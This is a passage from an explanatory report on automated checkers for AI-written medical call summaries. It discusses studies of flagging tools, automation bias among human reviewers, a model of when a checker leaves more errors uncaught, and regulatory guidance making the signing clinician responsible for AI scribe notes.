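A checker can also tell a reviewer where to look. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks doubtful sentences in a medical summary in red. It also marks important sentences in the source in blue if the summary seems to have left them out. On the nurse's call, it should mark the soft abdomen in red and the remark about penicillin in blue. The system sets its thresholds using labelled examples, so an organisation can choose how many missed errors it will tolerate.

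In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by three clinicians, the share of omissions that the clinicians detected themselves rose from 50.4% without software flags to 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The share with flags was 79.0% when it included every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. Reviews took no longer with the flags, and the clinicians' edits improved the summaries about equally with and without them.

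Jain and colleagues found a clearer benefit from dividing the work. Their fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. When people judged the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the evidence. These figures use the majority verdict of several people on each sentence, and a helpline could rarely spare that many reviewers. Nobody would review the sentences left to the fact-checker, and it was wrong about roughly 8% of them.

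### When a checker does more harm than good

A checker helps by catching errors that the reviewer would have missed, and does harm if the reviewer then reads the unmarked text less carefully. If the reviewer corrects every error that the checker flags, the share of errors reaching the record is

errors that escape = (1 − d) × (1 − h)

where d is the checker's detection rate and h is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. The table compares two kinds of reviewer, starting with 100 errors.

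| Reviewer | Errors that escape with no checker | With a checker that flags 70% | With a checker that flags 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 74% alone, but 40% of what a checker has passed | 26 | 18 | 45 |
| Catches 30% alone, but 16% of what a checker has passed | 70 | 25 | 63 |

The first row uses the rates from the news-article experiment. The second starts from roughly the physicians' rate on patient messages and assumes that scrutiny falls by the same proportion. The checker has to catch about 57% of errors to make up for the drop in the careful reviewer's attention, but only 17% for the less careful reviewer, who has less attention to lose.

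The fact-listing pipeline detected about 25% of planted omissions. A general "pass" from a checker with that detection rate could therefore leave a careful nurse's records with more omissions than before. The pass would be less misleading if it listed what the software had and hadn't checked, such as "doses and dates match the transcript; not checked for missing information".

False alarms affect whether reviewers act on the flags at all. In a collection of doctor-patient conversations that Bedi and colleagues used, the system flagged an average of 3.7 of about 27 sentences in each summary, but only about one of those was unsupported. It also marked 15 of the 52 sentences in the transcript as possible omissions. A reviewer could manage that many flags, but for one collection of hospital discharge summaries, the system marked an average of 236 source sentences, almost two-thirds of the record,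 which gives a reviewer very little direction.

Reviewers may stop using a checker that is often wrong. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of people checking articles that contained data, one participant abandoned an automatic checker for the rest of the session after its first verdict was wrong. Abandoning a checker has a downside if it is usually right, but some distrust of this one was justified. It recognised only 12 of 29 misleading claims and labelled most of the others as verified, while the participants who used it recognised 15.

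Too few flags can cause the opposite problem, because people may treat unmarked text as approved. The evidence comes from a different task, judging news posts that contained real or AI-generated images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people relied on the presence or absence of an "AI" label to decide whether a post was true. The labels helped them reject false claims shown with labelled images, but also had significant negative side effects.

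It should also matter whether the reviewer was on the call. The nurse remembers that she did not examine the caller's abdomen and that she withdrew the ibuprofen, so she has evidence that the checker lacks, including about words the speech recogniser got wrong. A supervisor or the next doctor has only the text, so the checker's mark may be their main reason to believe it. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of reviewer, and someone who was on the call can still miss errors, since the physicians who edited replies to patients missed a misspelled drug name in front of them.

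An organisation can make better use of the nurse's memory by asking what she remembers before she sees the draft. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision first. The nurse could enter the allergies, current medicines and final advice as the call ends, and the software could then show her where her entries differ from the summary. This would take up some of the time the summariser was meant to save.

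### Who answers for an escaped error?

Under official medical guidance, the person who signs a note has the main responsibility for it. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health services, 13 of which dealt directly with AI scribes. The documents treat an AI-written note as a draft until a clinician has reviewed and approved it. Atiku calls this the "drafting fiction" because approval is supposed to make the text safe, even though the guidance has little detail on the work involved.

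The Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells clinicians that the scribe is "not responsible for the notes" and that they must confirm the content is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy regulator requires review before a note enters the record. It also expects the software to label unreviewed notes and prevent anyone from sharing them. NHS England warns adopters about automation bias and requires them to appoint a clinical safety officer and document the risks.

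Atiku found that these documents largely leave undefined how to carry out the review and how much time to spend on it, and that approving a product does not help a clinician find the error in a particular note. One NHS testing report found errors in the summaries of every product it covered, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who had learned a product's usual errors could therefore miss different ones after an update. Atiku recommends that guidance define a reasonable standard of checking and protect time for it.

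Under this guidance, the nurse would still be responsible for the warfarin error if she signed the invented note after a checker had passed it, because the checker's pass does not replace her review. Her employer has separate duties to assess the system and monitor its risks, and the supplier has to provide safety evidence. These are official expectations, not court rulings, so they don't settle how a court would divide the blame if her employer had given her 30 seconds per note and a green tick. The guidance covers healthcare, so a debt-advice line or an insurer would have to check its own regulator's rules.

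The record should at least show who or what checked the summary. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of university students using AI-written material that an expert had checked, found that the students relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the material themselves. The paper warns that such a label can remain after the checking has become cursory, and recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. A call summary would then have separate entries for the software's comparison with the transcript and the nurse's own review, so that a later reader would not mistake one for the other.
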